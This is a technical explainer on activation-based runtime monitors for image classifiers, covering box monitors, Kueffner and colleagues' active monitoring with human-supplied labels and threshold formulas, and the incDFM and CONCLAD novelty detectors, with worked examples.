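# Neural network activation monitors that learn new classes and corrected labels during operation

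## What activation monitors do and which parts of them can change

An activation monitor is a program that runs beside a neural network and accepts or flags each prediction. It compares numbers from inside the network with those the training data produced there, and flags the prediction when they do not match. Researchers have built such monitors mainly for image classifiers, usually with self-driving cars and aircraft in mind. Most monitors stay fixed once built, but some change during use. A person or another source supplies the true label of a flagged input, and the monitor expands or revises the set of inputs it treats as known.

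A classifier needs a monitor because it assigns every image to one class from a fixed list, and the list has no entry for "none of these". *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, a survey by Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), gives the example of a network trained only on dogs and cats that receives a picture of a fox. The network will still output "dog" or "cat". The fox belongs to a novel class, meaning one the network never learned to recognise.

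Ordinary training does nothing to lower a network's confidence when an input belongs to a class it wasn't trained on, as Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) observe in *Outside the Box*. They plotted the confidence scores of a network that knew three classes of clothing and received pictures from a fourth. The scores for the unknown garments tended to be at the same extremes as the scores for the known ones, often near full confidence in a single class.

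Activation monitors therefore use an earlier stage of the computation. A neural network passes an image through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers, one per neuron. The monitor reads one of these layers, called the feature layer, which is usually close to the output. The layer's list of values for one input is that input's activation vector. The method assumes, as Henzinger and colleagues state explicitly, that near the output, images give similar vectors if they belong to the same class and different ones otherwise. If this holds, each class occupies its own region of the space of vectors, and the vector for a fox should fall outside the regions for dogs and cats.

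### The box monitor

Henzinger and colleagues' design is the simplest to follow, and much of the later work starts from it. They build the monitor one class at a time after the network has finished training.

For each class, they run the network over the labelled training images and record the activation vector of every image that it classifies correctly. Leaving out the misclassified images is optional, but their experiments suggested that it makes the monitor overlook fewer bad inputs. (*Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) instead builds monitors from both correct and incorrect behaviour.) A clustering algorithm then sorts the class's vectors into groups, starting with a few and adding more until another group brings little improvement. The vectors are grouped because one class may fill several separate areas,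 and a single box around all of them would also enclose the empty space in between.

The tightest possible box around each group is defined by the smallest and largest value that each neuron took. For a layer of 40 neurons, the box consists of 40 intervals, or 80 numbers, regardless of how many images went into it. All the boxes of a class together make up its known region. In operation, the network first predicts a class. The monitor then checks only the boxes of that class and accepts the prediction if the activation vector lies inside at least one of them.

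The paper gives an example with two neurons and two classes, here called A and B. The training images of class A produce four vectors: (0.3, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.4, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48). Those of class B produce five: (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.3), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.3) and (0, 0.39). With one group per class, the box for A is [0.3, 0.52] × [0.45, 0.51] and the box for B is [0, 0.04] × [0.27, 0.39].

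Suppose the network classifies a new image as B, with activation vector (0.06, 0.41). Both values exceed the upper limits of B's box, so the monitor raises a warning. A person looks at the image and confirms that it is a B. To accept similar inputs from then on, the monitor raises both upper limits, and the box becomes [0, 0.06] × [0.27, 0.41]. The update only compares each new value with the old minimum and maximum, so it needs no stored training images. The enlarged box also admits every other vector in the added margin, labelled or not. When a class has several boxes, the monitor needs a way to choose which of them to stretch, or whether to start a new one. Henzinger and colleagues note that a clustering algorithm that works on a stream of data could do this.

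Boxes are crude but fast. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a box monitor reading four layers checked 10,000 images in about two seconds on a laptop. The same team also tested octagons, which are boxes with extra diagonal limits that fit the data more closely. Octagons took 121 seconds on a single layer, and boxes over four layers caught more novel digits and raised fewer needless warnings.

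### What the boxes guarantee

Henzinger and colleagues state two propositions about the monitor. The first is that the monitor always accepts the network's prediction for an input used to build it, because that input's activation vector lies inside the box drawn around it. The guarantee does not cover training images that the network misclassified, because their vectors were not used to build the boxes.

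The second proposition concerns a monitor whose boxes have stopped growing, meaning that no further input of a known class would enlarge them. Such a monitor accepts every correct prediction, so when it raises a warning, the input does not belong to the class that the network predicted. A needless warning is therefore a sign that the boxes are still too small and the monitor needs more data.

No one can confirm in operation that the boxes have reached this state, since the condition covers all inputs of the known classes, including future ones. The researchers simulated it on four image collections (digits, clothing, everyday objects and German traffic signs). They trained networks on some of the classes, extended the boxes with the test images of those classes, and ran the monitor on the whole test set. The needless warnings disappeared, as the first proposition already implies for images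 inside the boxes. The more informative result is that the monitor often caught almost the same share of novel inputs as before the boxes were extended. The traffic signs showed that a real monitor can be far from convergence. With fewer than 1,000 training images per class, the boxes were too small, and the researchers had to use coarser groups and widen every box by 10%.

Neither proposition guarantees that the monitor is right to accept an input. A vector inside a box may come from any kind of input that produces values in that range, although a vector outside all the boxes of a class certainly differs from the recorded ones in at least one neuron. In one of the paper's plots, for a network trained on two digit classes, most images of a third digit fell outside the boxes, but three fell within a box of one known class in the two dimensions shown. If they are also inside that box in the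 remaining dimensions, the monitor flags them only when the network predicts the other class. More training data cannot fix this, since it only makes the boxes larger. Henzinger and colleagues suggest running a different kind of detector in parallel.

How often this happens depends on how closely the foreign images resemble the familiar ones. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, replaced the yes-or-no test with a score that counts how many limits a vector breaks, and added readings from earlier layers. They measured how often a foreign image scores as more anomalous than a familiar one, where guessing would give 50%. For a network trained on the 100 classes of the CIFAR-100 collection, the score achieved 88.0% against images from very different collections, such as house numbers and textures, and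 77.5% against images of similar everyday objects. A rival method, which stores the training vectors and measures the distance to the nearest ones, did worse on the very different images (82.4%) but better on the similar ones (80.2%).

### What can change during operation

The known region is the most obvious part to change, as in the example above. Henzinger and colleagues treat a correct but flagged vector just outside the box as a sign that the box is too tight, and one far away as a sign that the training data lacked a whole kind of image. Stretching the old box is natural for the near vector, but for the distant one, adding a new box would enclose less unexplored space.

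An operator can also adjust a monitor's threshold, the point at which it stops accepting inputs. In the plain box monitor, this is the edge of the box, and the operator can widen all boxes by a common factor without labelling anything. On MNIST, with five known digits and five unknown, a factor of 0.09 was enough to remove every needless warning. Other monitors compute a score and compare it with a threshold. The monitor in *Into the unknown* (Kueffner, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) measures the distance to the nearest cluster centre and keeps a separate threshold for each class. *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) distinguishes systems that adapt only the threshold from those that also relearn the score. If the score stays the same, loosening the threshold lets in more familiar and more unfamiliar inputs together, and only a better score or a better-shaped region can separate them.

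The list of classes can also grow, but this requires changing a network as well as the monitor. A box monitor looks up its boxes by the predicted class, so a box for foxes has no effect until some network can output "fox". Kueffner and colleagues copy the network, replace the copy's last layer with one that has room for the extra class, and train it on the labelled images collected so far. They then build the monitor's region for that class. The enlarged copy assists the monitoring but does not replace the original network.

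Changing the network itself has the widest effects. Retraining alters the activation vectors of all images, including old ones, so boxes drawn beforehand describe values that the feature layer may no longer produce. The first proposition then no longer holds until someone rebuilds the monitor from the retrained network. Retraining can also affect safety proofs. Engineers sometimes prove that a network's output is safe for every input in a stated region, and use the monitor to check that inputs stay in that region. Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, point out that such a proof may fail when the region grows or when the network's parameters change slightly.

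### Flagged inputs, false alarms and misses

Which of these changes is right depends on why the monitor raised its warning, and Kueffner and colleagues distinguish three cases. The input may belong to a novel class, like the fox. It may belong to a known class but have been misclassified, such as a dog labelled "cat". Or the network may have been right and the monitor reacted to something harmless, as could happen with a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. For a novel class, their system retrains the network with an extra class once enough examples have accumulated. For misclassifications, it retrains the network on the existing classes if accuracy has dropped too far. For warnings about correct predictions, it adjusts the monitor and leaves the network unchanged.

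The activation vector does not show which case applies. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) fitted a box monitor to a network that locates runways in landing images. They explain that the values inside a network reflect both the input and the network's interpretation of it, so an odd vector may mean an unfamiliar scene or a familiar scene misread. They conclude that researchers should judge such monitors by whether the flagged predictions were wrong, and should keep the name "out-of-distribution monitor" for programs that examine only the input. Because of this ambiguity, a monitor that learns needs a label from an outside authority, often a person, before it can choose the right update.

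Two groups of papers use "false positive" in opposite senses. For Henzinger, Kueffner and their colleagues, a "positive" is a warning, so a false positive is a needless warning. Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, call an input positive when the system takes it for a familiar one, so their false positive is a foreign input that gets through. They regard this as the more dangerous error because a doctor can still examine a scan that the system needlessly set aside, but not a diseased one that it passed as normal. Yamada and colleagues follow the same usage. The false positive rates of 60 to 96% that Vishwakarma and colleagues report for standard detectors therefore mean that these detectors let most foreign images pass, not that they give too many warnings.

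From here on, a false alarm is a warning about a correct prediction, and a miss is an input that the monitor accepted but should have flagged. Misses include both novel inputs and misclassified inputs from known classes, but the error rates in the two human-feedback papers count only foreign inputs.

Warning precision is the share of warnings that were justified. If 160 of 200 warnings concern novel or misclassified inputs, it is 0.8. Kueffner and colleagues use it to decide when to adjust their monitor, with a target of 0.9. It is convenient because it requires labels only for flagged inputs, and the authority supplies those anyway. However, it does not measure misses, because the accepted inputs have no labels. If a monitor should flag a thousand foxes but flags only ten inputs, all of them foxes, it has perfect warning precision and 990 misses. Estimating misses requires audit labelling,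 which means also asking for the labels of a random share of the accepted inputs.

### Four views of how a monitor should change

Kueffner and colleagues would send every flagged input to a human authority, whose answers would determine whether the network or the monitor changes. In *CONCLAD*, Rios, Ndiour and colleagues (2024) call reliance on such oracles "commonplace albeit unrealistic". Their detector assigns its own labels, known as pseudo-labels, to the new inputs it scores as most clearly novel, and humans label only about one input in a hundred. Vishwakarma and colleagues would restrict how far the boundary moves so that a statistical bound on the rate of accepted foreign inputs stays under a chosen limit, such as 5%. If a safety proof uses the known region as an assumption, the work of Cheng and Yan supports a stricter rule that engineers should prove safety again for the enlarged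 region before the monitor starts accepting inputs from it.

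## The case for asking a person about every flagged input

A monitor that never changes becomes less useful once the network it monitors learns something new. Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger (2021), in *Active Monitoring of Neural Networks*, illustrate the problem with a robot assistant that moves into a new home. Its network was trained on a fixed set of objects and gives every other object a label from that set. These mistakes can accumulate unnoticed. The usual remedy is to detect the unfamiliar images, add them to the training data and retrain the network from scratch. This is inefficient, and the robot remains prone to these mistakes until someone has collected enough images.

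A fixed monitor keeps flagging a new class even after the network is retrained to recognise it. Suppose the residents have labelled several hundred pictures of their kettle, and the network has learned to recognise it. The monitor still has regions only for the original classes, so it flags the kettle just as it flags a toaster that nobody has labelled. In the researchers' terms, it cannot distinguish "known" from "unknown" novelties. Every warning about a correctly recognised kettle is a false alarm, and a person who receives many of these may overlook the warning about the toaster.

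Lukina and colleagues therefore propose active monitoring, in which the monitor learns along with the network from labels that a person supplies during operation. Kueffner and colleagues, including all three of the original researchers, extended the method in 2023. Other techniques let a classifier adjust itself during use, but the 2023 team objects that people cannot interpret what those techniques do. Active monitoring makes each change only after a person supplies a label, and the team wants that person to remain the system's "ultimate trustee". They did not test whether people understand such a system better.

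The name "active monitoring" comes from active learning, in which a program selects the examples that a person should label, so that it needs fewer labels. One variant works on a stream of data and requests labels only for inputs in a region of uncertainty. Active monitoring does the same, using the monitor's warnings to identify the uncertain inputs. Active learning is meant to make the classifier as accurate as possible, but Lukina and colleagues judge their method mainly by how well the monitor detects bad predictions during operation.

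### From a box to a distance

The box monitor of Henzinger and colleagues outputs only yes or no. It can still adapt, because a box can stretch to include a new vector, as the earlier example showed, so Kueffner and colleagues' conclusion that monitors of this kind cannot adapt is too strong. Wu and colleagues, who also use boxes, suggest that updating the boxes during operation would let a monitor keep learning. However, a yes-or-no monitor doesn't measure how far outside the box a vector lies. With that measure, the monitor can move its boundary part of the way towards a flagged vector, and the person who labels the image can see how unusual it was.

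Like the box monitor, the new monitor starts from clusters of each class's activation vectors. The researchers record the centre of each cluster and, for each dimension, the radius of the box around it. The distance of a new vector *p* from a cluster with centre *c* and radii *r* is

distance(*p*, cluster) = the largest value of |*cᵢ* − *pᵢ*| / *rᵢ* over all dimensions *i*.

If a class has several clusters, a vector's distance to the class is its distance to the nearest cluster. To be close to the class, the vector must be close to that cluster in every dimension. The monitor flags the prediction if the distance to the predicted class exceeds that class's threshold, which starts at 1.

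In the earlier example, class B had the box [0, 0.04] × [0.27, 0.39], whose centre is (0.02, 0.33) and whose radii are 0.02 and 0.06. Suppose the network classifies a new image as B, with activation vector (0.056, 0.384). The first value is 0.036 from the centre, or 1.8 radii, and the second is 0.054 from the centre, or 0.9 radii. The distance to this cluster is the larger of these, 1.8. If class B had a second cluster with centre (0.1, 0.4) and radii of 0.02 and 0.04, the image would be 2.2 radii away from it in the first dimension and 0.4 in the second, so the distance would be 2.2. The distance to class B is the smaller of the two cluster distances, 1.8. The monitor raises a warning because this is above 1.

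Dividing by the radius accounts for how much each neuron's values varied in training. The second neuron deviated further in absolute terms, but its values had also varied three times as much, so its deviation is less remarkable. Straight-line distance ignores such differences in scale, and Kueffner and colleagues found it unsuitable for networks whose neurons have different ranges. They also decided against the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how the dimensions vary together, because their own measure takes less computation. According to *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey that describes this monitor as a filter based on the distance to cluster centres, reading many hidden-layer values can demand too much computation for some real-time systems. With Kueffner and colleagues' measure, the computation for each cluster grows only in proportion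 to the number of neurons, and the largest layer in the experiments had 256.

The example used the midpoint of the box as the centre. The researchers cluster with k-means, which instead places the centre at the average of the vectors, and they do not say how they reconcile this with the radius of the box. The five training vectors of class B average (0.012, 0.318). If the monitor measures from that point and keeps radii of 0.02 and 0.06, two of the five training images have distances of 1.4 and 1.2, and the monitor would flag them at the starting threshold. The distance monitor is therefore guaranteed to accept the correctly classified images used to build it only if the centre is the midpoint or the radius reaches the furthest vector on either side.

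In practice, the researchers first apply principal component analysis, which replaces the neuron values with a smaller number of weighted combinations that capture most of the variation. In their experience, this tends to move the classes further apart and makes the warnings more precise, although the method also works without it.

### From a warning to a label

The system classifies each image, reads the feature layer and computes the distance to the predicted class. If the distance is within the threshold, the system returns the prediction. Otherwise, it sends the image to the authority, together with the distance as a measure of confidence in the warning. The authority only has to give the correct label. The system then adds the labelled image to its stored dataset, which initially consists of the training data.

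The system may adjust the monitor after a false alarm and retrain the network after a justified warning. It waits before making either change because a single label is weak evidence and retraining takes time. Kueffner and colleagues set a separate trigger for each change.

After a false alarm, the system adjusts the monitor only if the share of justified warnings is below a threshold, such as 0.9. Suppose 180 of the first 200 warnings were justified, which is exactly 0.9. If the image of class B then triggers warning 201 and the authority confirms that it is a B, the warning was a false alarm. The share falls to 0.896, and the system adjusts the monitor. The user chooses the threshold, and the researchers suggest basing it on the monitor's initial performance. They do not specify whether the share covers all warnings so far or only recent ones.

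The system retrains the network to recognise a new class once the authority has labelled enough images of it. The required number is 5% of the average number of images per class in the initial dataset. This is 300 for MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of ten digits, and 120 for EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten letters and digits with 112,800 training images in 47 classes. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the researchers lowered the share to 1%, which gives 50 images. Only flagged images count towards these totals, because the authority never sees the others.

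The system also retrains the network if its accuracy falls below 95% of the original network's accuracy on a test set of its known classes. A network that started at 99% would reach this point at about 94%. The 2021 conference paper by Lukina and colleagues uses the word "precision" for accuracy, defining it as the share of classifications that are correct. A stricter accuracy requirement requires people to label more images before the network can adapt successfully, so the researchers expect that a new class will at first need more than the 5% minimum.

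The accuracy trigger may fire even when the network is doing as well as before on the images that the monitor accepts. The system measures current accuracy on labelled images held out from retraining, all of which come from warnings. A working monitor flags mainly images that the network gets wrong, so accuracy on these images should be lower than on the whole stream. The system compares this figure with the original accuracy, which was measured on an ordinary test set.

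### How far the threshold moves

When warning precision is too low, the system makes two adjustments after a false alarm. It first updates the cluster centres using the labelled images collected so far. It then raises the threshold of the class concerned:

new threshold = old threshold + (distance − old threshold) × required count / class count

The difference in brackets is how much the threshold would have to rise to accept the flagged image. The required count is the number of labels the system needs before it learns a new class, and the class count is the number of images of this class it has collected. Kueffner and colleagues include this fraction so that one outlier has less influence on a class with many images.

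In the earlier example, the image of class B has a distance of 1.8, the old threshold is 1 and the required count is 300, so the full gap is 0.8. If the class count is 6,000, the fraction is 0.05 and the new threshold is 1.04. If the class count is 600, the fraction is 0.5 and the new threshold is 1.4. In both cases, the monitor would still flag the same image if it appeared again and the cluster centres had not moved. If the class count is exactly 300, the threshold rises to 1.8, which is just enough for the monitor to accept the image.

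If the count is only 100, the fraction is 3 and the new threshold is 3.4. The monitor then accepts vectors far beyond the one that the authority labelled. The fraction is meant to reduce the effect of an outlier, but here it triples that effect. The formula sets no upper limit, so a count of 1 would give a threshold of 241, and the monitor would hardly ever flag a prediction of this class again.

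Whether this can happen to an original class depends on which images the system counts. The researchers define the class count as the number of images of the class "already collected" in the dataset X. Since X starts as the training data, a digit in MNIST would start with a count of about 6,000, and each adjustment would close only about 5% of the gap. But for the trigger that adds a new class, they count only images labelled by the authority. If the same rule applied to the threshold, the count for an original class would start at zero, and the first adjustments could be very large.

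The stated purpose of the fraction suggests that the count includes the training data. The required count is 5% of the average class size, so the threshold would then be too high only for an original class with less than 5% of the average number of images. The code that Lukina and colleagues released for the 2021 experiments could settle the question. It includes a script that runs all the experiments, but the accompanying instructions do not explain the count. VeriXAI's later release, *into-the-unknown-extended*, covers a separate set of retraining experiments and refers users to the earlier code for active monitoring.

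A newly learned class differs from an original one under either interpretation, because it enters the network when its count reaches the required number, and the fraction is then close to 1. At a count of 320, the image in the example would raise the threshold to 1.75. A single false alarm closes almost the whole gap for a new class, compared with about a twentieth for an original digit. The monitor therefore expands classes fastest when it has the least data on them.

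In the earlier example, stretching the box moved only the limits that the new vector had exceeded. A threshold of 1.4 instead makes every box of the class 40% wider in every dimension, including those in which the flagged image was ordinary. The formula can only raise the threshold, and the method has no step that lowers it after a miss.

### Adding a class to the network

When enough images of a novel class have accumulated, the system trains a copy of the network to recognise it. It uses transfer learning, which reuses the layers of an existing network for a new task instead of starting from random values. The system removes the output layer and any other layers after the last fully connected one (a layer in which every neuron receives input from all neurons in the previous layer). It then attaches a new output layer with one output for each class, old and new, and trains the modified copy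 on the stored dataset. If several novel classes have enough labels, the system can add them at the same time.

Training on new classes can make a network worse at the old ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. To reduce it, Kueffner and colleagues keep a sample of the original training data and retrain only when a trigger condition is met. An operator therefore has to store training images for as long as the system runs, whereas the simple update of a box monitor needs only the old limits.

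To give the monitor a region for the new class, the system then runs the images of that class through the retrained copy, sorts the resulting vectors into clusters and sets the threshold to 1. When the copy later classifies an object as a kettle, the monitor can compare that object with other kettles. A toaster should still be far from every cluster of the predicted class, so the system can now distinguish the two novelties.

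The regions of the old classes become outdated if retraining alters the layers up to the feature layer, and the researchers do not state whether they hold those layers fixed. Their description mentions building regions only for the new classes, but their pseudocode rebuilds the entire monitor from the retrained copy and the enlarged dataset. A complete rebuild keeps the monitor consistent with the copy. It also draws the old classes' clusters around every image that people have since labelled, so a class's region can grow even if its threshold has never moved. The description does not specify whether an old class keeps its raised threshold after a rebuild.

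Kueffner and colleagues use the retrained copy only to assist the monitoring, so that they can detect novel classes without making the original network perform worse. This precaution is sensible because the copy has seen far fewer images of the new classes than a normally trained network would have, and it was generally less accurate in the experiments. A poor round of retraining therefore damages the monitoring but leaves the main classifier unchanged.

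The precaution also limits what the system gains from learning. The original network still has no output for "kettle", so the robot can treat the object as a kettle only if another component uses the copy's output. The researchers deliberately leave open what should happen after a warning, and they do not describe which network a system should follow when the original outputs "vase" and the copy outputs "kettle".

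### How many warnings were justified

To test the method, Kueffner and colleagues trained networks on about half the classes of five image collections and then presented images from all classes. They compared four monitors within the same system, with the same rules for retraining the network. These were the distance monitor, the box monitor, one that flagged predictions when the network's confidence score fell below 0.9, and one that raised warnings at random. The table gives the average warning precision over five runs.

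| Image collection | Distance | Box | Confidence score | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| German traffic signs | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| Letters and digits (EMNIST) | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.39 |

The distance monitor had the highest warning precision on four of the five collections. The random monitor is the baseline, since its precision is roughly the share of all images that should have triggered a warning. For the digits, 48% of the random monitor's warnings were justified, compared with 81% of the distance monitor's. This is a clear improvement, but about one in five of the distance monitor's warnings was still a false alarm.

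Traffic signs were the exception. Signs share many features, so once the system had learned most of the classes, the remaining ones were often close to a known class. Distance then did little to separate new classes from known ones, and both the box monitor and the plain confidence score did better than the distance monitor.

Only the distance monitor adapted its threshold, so these figures do not separate the benefit of measuring distance from the benefit of adapting the threshold. A separate test on MNIST partly addresses this. The distance monitor was more precise with a moving threshold than with a fixed one, and more precise with principal component analysis than without it. The threshold's starting value also made a difference, so 1 may not be the best choice for another network.

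Average precision stayed below the target of 0.9 on every collection, so the condition for raising thresholds must have held for much of each run. In these experiments, that condition did little to limit the monitor's expansion.

### What the method assumes

The most important assumption is that an authority can give the correct label for any image. Kueffner and colleagues acknowledge that a person can do this in many applications, but that no such authority may exist in others, such as medical imaging. The method has no step for checking a label or withdrawing it later. If the network classifies a fox as a dog and the authority carelessly agrees, the system records a false alarm and may enlarge the region for dogs. The experiments could not reveal this problem because every image in their datasets already had a label.

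The researchers also assumed in their experiments that the authority answers immediately. The general method doesn't require this, since people can label flagged images in batches, and the researchers expect this only to delay the adaptation. But a moving robot has to respond to the unknown object before the label arrives, and the method does not cover how it should respond. Retraining also takes time, so the researchers suggest that time-critical systems postpone it to non-critical phases.

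A third assumption is that each new class has enough images for the network to learn it. The experiments met this assumption easily because images of novel classes appeared throughout the stream in large numbers. But if the network requires 300 images of a class, it would never learn an object that appears only ten times, even if the monitor flagged the object correctly and a person labeled it each time. Kueffner and colleagues mention methods that learn from few examples but do not build one into their system.

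The precision target depends on how common novel inputs are, which the researchers do not list among their assumptions. A monitor might flag 90% of novel images and 10% of familiar ones, on a network that classifies all familiar images correctly. If half of 10,000 images are novel, it raises 4,500 justified warnings and 500 false alarms, so its warning precision is 0.9. If only 1% are novel, it raises 90 justified warnings and 990 false alarms, and its precision falls to 0.083. The monitor distinguishes the images equally well in both cases, but in the second the system would keep raising its thresholds in response to false alarms. About half the images were novel at the start of the experiments, whereas a deployed system may go for long periods without receiving a novel input. Kueffner and colleagues name rare novelties as a subject for future work. Until someone tests the method under those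 conditions, an operator would have reason to set a precision target much lower than 0.9.

Finally, the system needs access to the values at the feature layer. A company that receives only the predicted class from another firm's online classifier could not build this monitor.

### When the safety requirements change

Lukina (2023), in *Combining Runtime Monitoring and Machine Learning with Human Feedback*, adds that people may change what they require of a system, as well as what it encounters changing. Lukina considers autonomous systems whose controllers, the programs that choose their actions, have learned from data. A monitor checks such a controller against a safety specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do, and reports violations to human operators. The monitor may miss dangers that the specification does not mention. If engineers inspect a failure, repair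 the system and revise the specification, the monitor should then check the revised specification. Lukina suggests that active learning can update the monitor efficiently for neural networks, and potentially for controllers whose inner workings are hidden.

This is a strong reason not to freeze a monitor permanently. After an accident, a monitor that still uses the old specification would fail to report behaviour that the engineers have ruled out. But the argument is a one-page outline without experiments, and it supports the need for updates better than this way of making them.

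Active monitoring learns from labels on individual images, so it can follow a new requirement only if people can express it as labels. Suppose a delivery robot collides with an electric scooter because its network classified the scooter as a bicycle, and the engineers decide that it must recognise scooters as a separate class. They could label scooter images and let the system learn the class from them. A new rule that the robot must keep two metres away from all vehicles cannot be expressed as labels, because it concerns the robot's actions and does not change the class of any image.

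Even the scooter's images might never reach the authority for labeling, because the monitor accepts them if they already lie within the region for bicycles. The engineers would then have to collect the images another way, such as by searching the robot's recordings from before the accident.

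## The case for letting the detector label most new inputs itself

Active monitoring depends on a person who labels every flagged input. Rios and colleagues, the Intel researchers who developed CONCLAD, criticise a similar dependence in continual learning, the study of models that keep learning from new data. Research in that field usually assumes an "oracle" that identifies the inputs from novel classes and supplies their labels, as Rios, Sydir and colleagues (2024) explain in *Uncertainty Quantification in Continual Open-World Learning*. They argue that a deployed system must find the novel inputs by itself, and that labelling all of them would cost too much.

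An active monitor already finds unfamiliar inputs without help, so only the argument about labelling effort applies to it. On MNIST, active monitoring needs 300 labelled images before it learns one new class. With a budget of 1.25%, CONCLAD could request 37 labels for all the new classes in a batch of 3,000 images, and it would make up the difference with pseudo-labels.

Some earlier systems also learn new classes without labels, but they often assume that old and new classes never arrive in the same batch, so they don't have to detect which inputs are new. But a home robot sees a new kettle among furniture it already knows. When old and new classes are mixed like this, these systems tend to assign new inputs to old classes with high confidence. Rios and colleagues therefore use batches in which two of every three images belong to old classes.

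### Feature reconstruction error

The Intel detectors test how foreign an image is by compressing its activation vector in a way that suits a known class, rebuilding the vector and measuring the loss. They use principal component analysis, as Kueffner and colleagues do, but fit it separately to each class. Compression keeps only a vector's position along the few directions in which the class's vectors vary most, and rebuilding turns these positions back into a full-length vector. The feature reconstruction error is the straight-line distance between the original and the result:

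error(*u*, class *m*) = ‖*u* − rebuiltₘ(*u*)‖

Vectors of class *m* should lose little, because the directions fit them, and vectors of other classes should lose more.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the training vectors of a class are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). They lie on one diagonal line, so a single direction describes them. The vector (3, 1) is off the line, so compression moves it to the nearest point on the line, (2, 2), giving a reconstruction error of √2, or about 1.4. A box monitor would accept this vector, since both values are between 1 and 3. The vector (10, 10) is far from any training vector, and the box monitor flags it, but its reconstruction error is 0 because it lies exactly on the line.

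The activation vectors come from a large network pre-trained on ImageNet photographs. In most experiments, its feature layer has 2,048 neurons. The researchers keep this network frozen and train only small components on top of it. To add a class, the detector fits one more set of principal components and leaves the older sets alone. Retraining therefore cannot make the old regions outdated, as it can in active monitoring. However, the detector can only separate classes that the frozen network already separates. If two plant species produce the same activation vectors, extra labels will not help.

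### One new class at a time

In 2022, the group (Rios, Ahuja and colleagues) presented *incDFM*, its first updating detector based on this measure. For each unlabelled image in a batch, incDFM computes the error for every old class and keeps the smallest. If even the smallest error is large, the image is unlike every old class.

incDFM selects new images over several rounds because a single low threshold would let in many old images, and a high one would leave too few images to model the new class. It first takes only the highest-scoring images and fits principal components to them, which gives a rough model of the new class. It then divides each remaining image's error for the old classes by its error under the rough model, selects the images with the highest ratios, and refits the model to everything selected so far. On CIFAR-10, incDFM detected new images 22% better with two rounds than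 with a single pass, and its performance peaked at about five rounds.

Every image that incDFM selects receives the same pseudo-label, the next free class number. This is correct only if each batch contains exactly one new class. Rios and colleagues concede in the CONCLAD paper that incDFM is not fully unsupervised, because it relies on this assumption.

If foxes and hedgehogs arrive together, incDFM fits one model to both. In the two-neuron example, the foxes might lie on a rising diagonal and the hedgehogs on a falling one. The model needs two directions to describe both lines, but two directions cover the whole plane. Every vector then has an error of 0, including those of dogs, and the model can no longer separate new classes from old ones. In the group's later tests, incDFM worked well with one new class per batch and got worse as the number of new classes increased.

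### The CONCLAD procedure

CONCLAD builds a separate model for each new class and uses a few human labels to find out which new classes are present. It processes each batch in several rounds.

The detector first computes each image's smallest error over the old classes and compares it with a threshold two standard deviations above the average for a validation set of known inputs. If no image exceeds the threshold, the procedure stops. Otherwise, the system picks a few of the images above the threshold at random and asks a person to label them, which identifies the new classes among them. The system may miss a class in the first queries but can still find it in later rounds.

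The system uses these labels to train a pseudo-labeller, a one-layer network with outputs only for the new classes. It also fits a first set of principal components to each new class. From the second round on, the pseudo-labeller proposes a new class for every image, and the detector computes

score = smallest error for any old class / error for the proposed new class

Suppose the system knows dogs and cats, and the first queries have turned up foxes and hedgehogs. Three images might then produce these invented values:

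| Image | Error for dogs | Error for cats | Proposed class | Error for proposed class | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 12 | Fox | 3 | 9 / 3 = 3.0 |
| Second | 2 | 7 | Fox | 8 | 2 / 8 = 0.25 |
| Third | 5 | 8 | Hedgehog | 4 | 5 / 4 = 1.25 |

The first image is far from both old classes and close to the foxes, so it can confidently be treated as new. The second is almost certainly a dog. The pseudo-labeller classifies it as a fox only because it has no output for dogs, and the low score corrects for this. The third is nearly as close to the dogs as to the hedgehogs, so it is ambiguous.

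If the validation scores average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the threshold is 1.2. The detector gives pseudo-labels to the top 20% of the images above the threshold, which would probably include the first image. It saves the human labels for images close to the threshold, and ranks them by

ambiguity = 1 / (score − threshold)²

The three images have ambiguities of about 0.3, 1.1 and 400, so the person would see the third one first. In the group's tests, choosing ambiguous images usually worked better than choosing the most novel ones.

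The system then retrains the pseudo-labeller and refits the components on all the labels and pseudo-labels collected so far, and scores the images again. The queries continue until the budget runs out. The detector then permanently stores the final components of each new class and treats foxes and hedgehogs as known from then on. The system discards the pseudo-labeller and trains a new one for the next batch.

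The score can be low for a new image that resembles neither the old classes nor the proposed one. If a badger has an error of 9 for dogs and 9 for the proposed class, its score is 1.0, which is below the threshold, even though the badger is as far from the old classes as the first image. The score is fairly close to the threshold, so a person may get to label the image. If the labeling budget runs out first, the system does not learn badgers from this batch, but they still match no known class and can be detected in the next one.

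The procedure would rarely stop by itself on a batch without new classes, because about 2.3% of old images would exceed the threshold if their scores follow a bell curve. The person's first answers would reveal the mistake, since every image would be a dog or a cat. Rios and colleagues also tested a version without this check, which replaces the person with k-means clustering. On average, it ranked a new image above an old one 79.1% of the time, compared with 84.7% for the version with human labels. Clustering also cannot name the classes it finds, so a robot would learn that "cluster 3" exists but not that it consists of foxes.

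### How one wrong label leads to others

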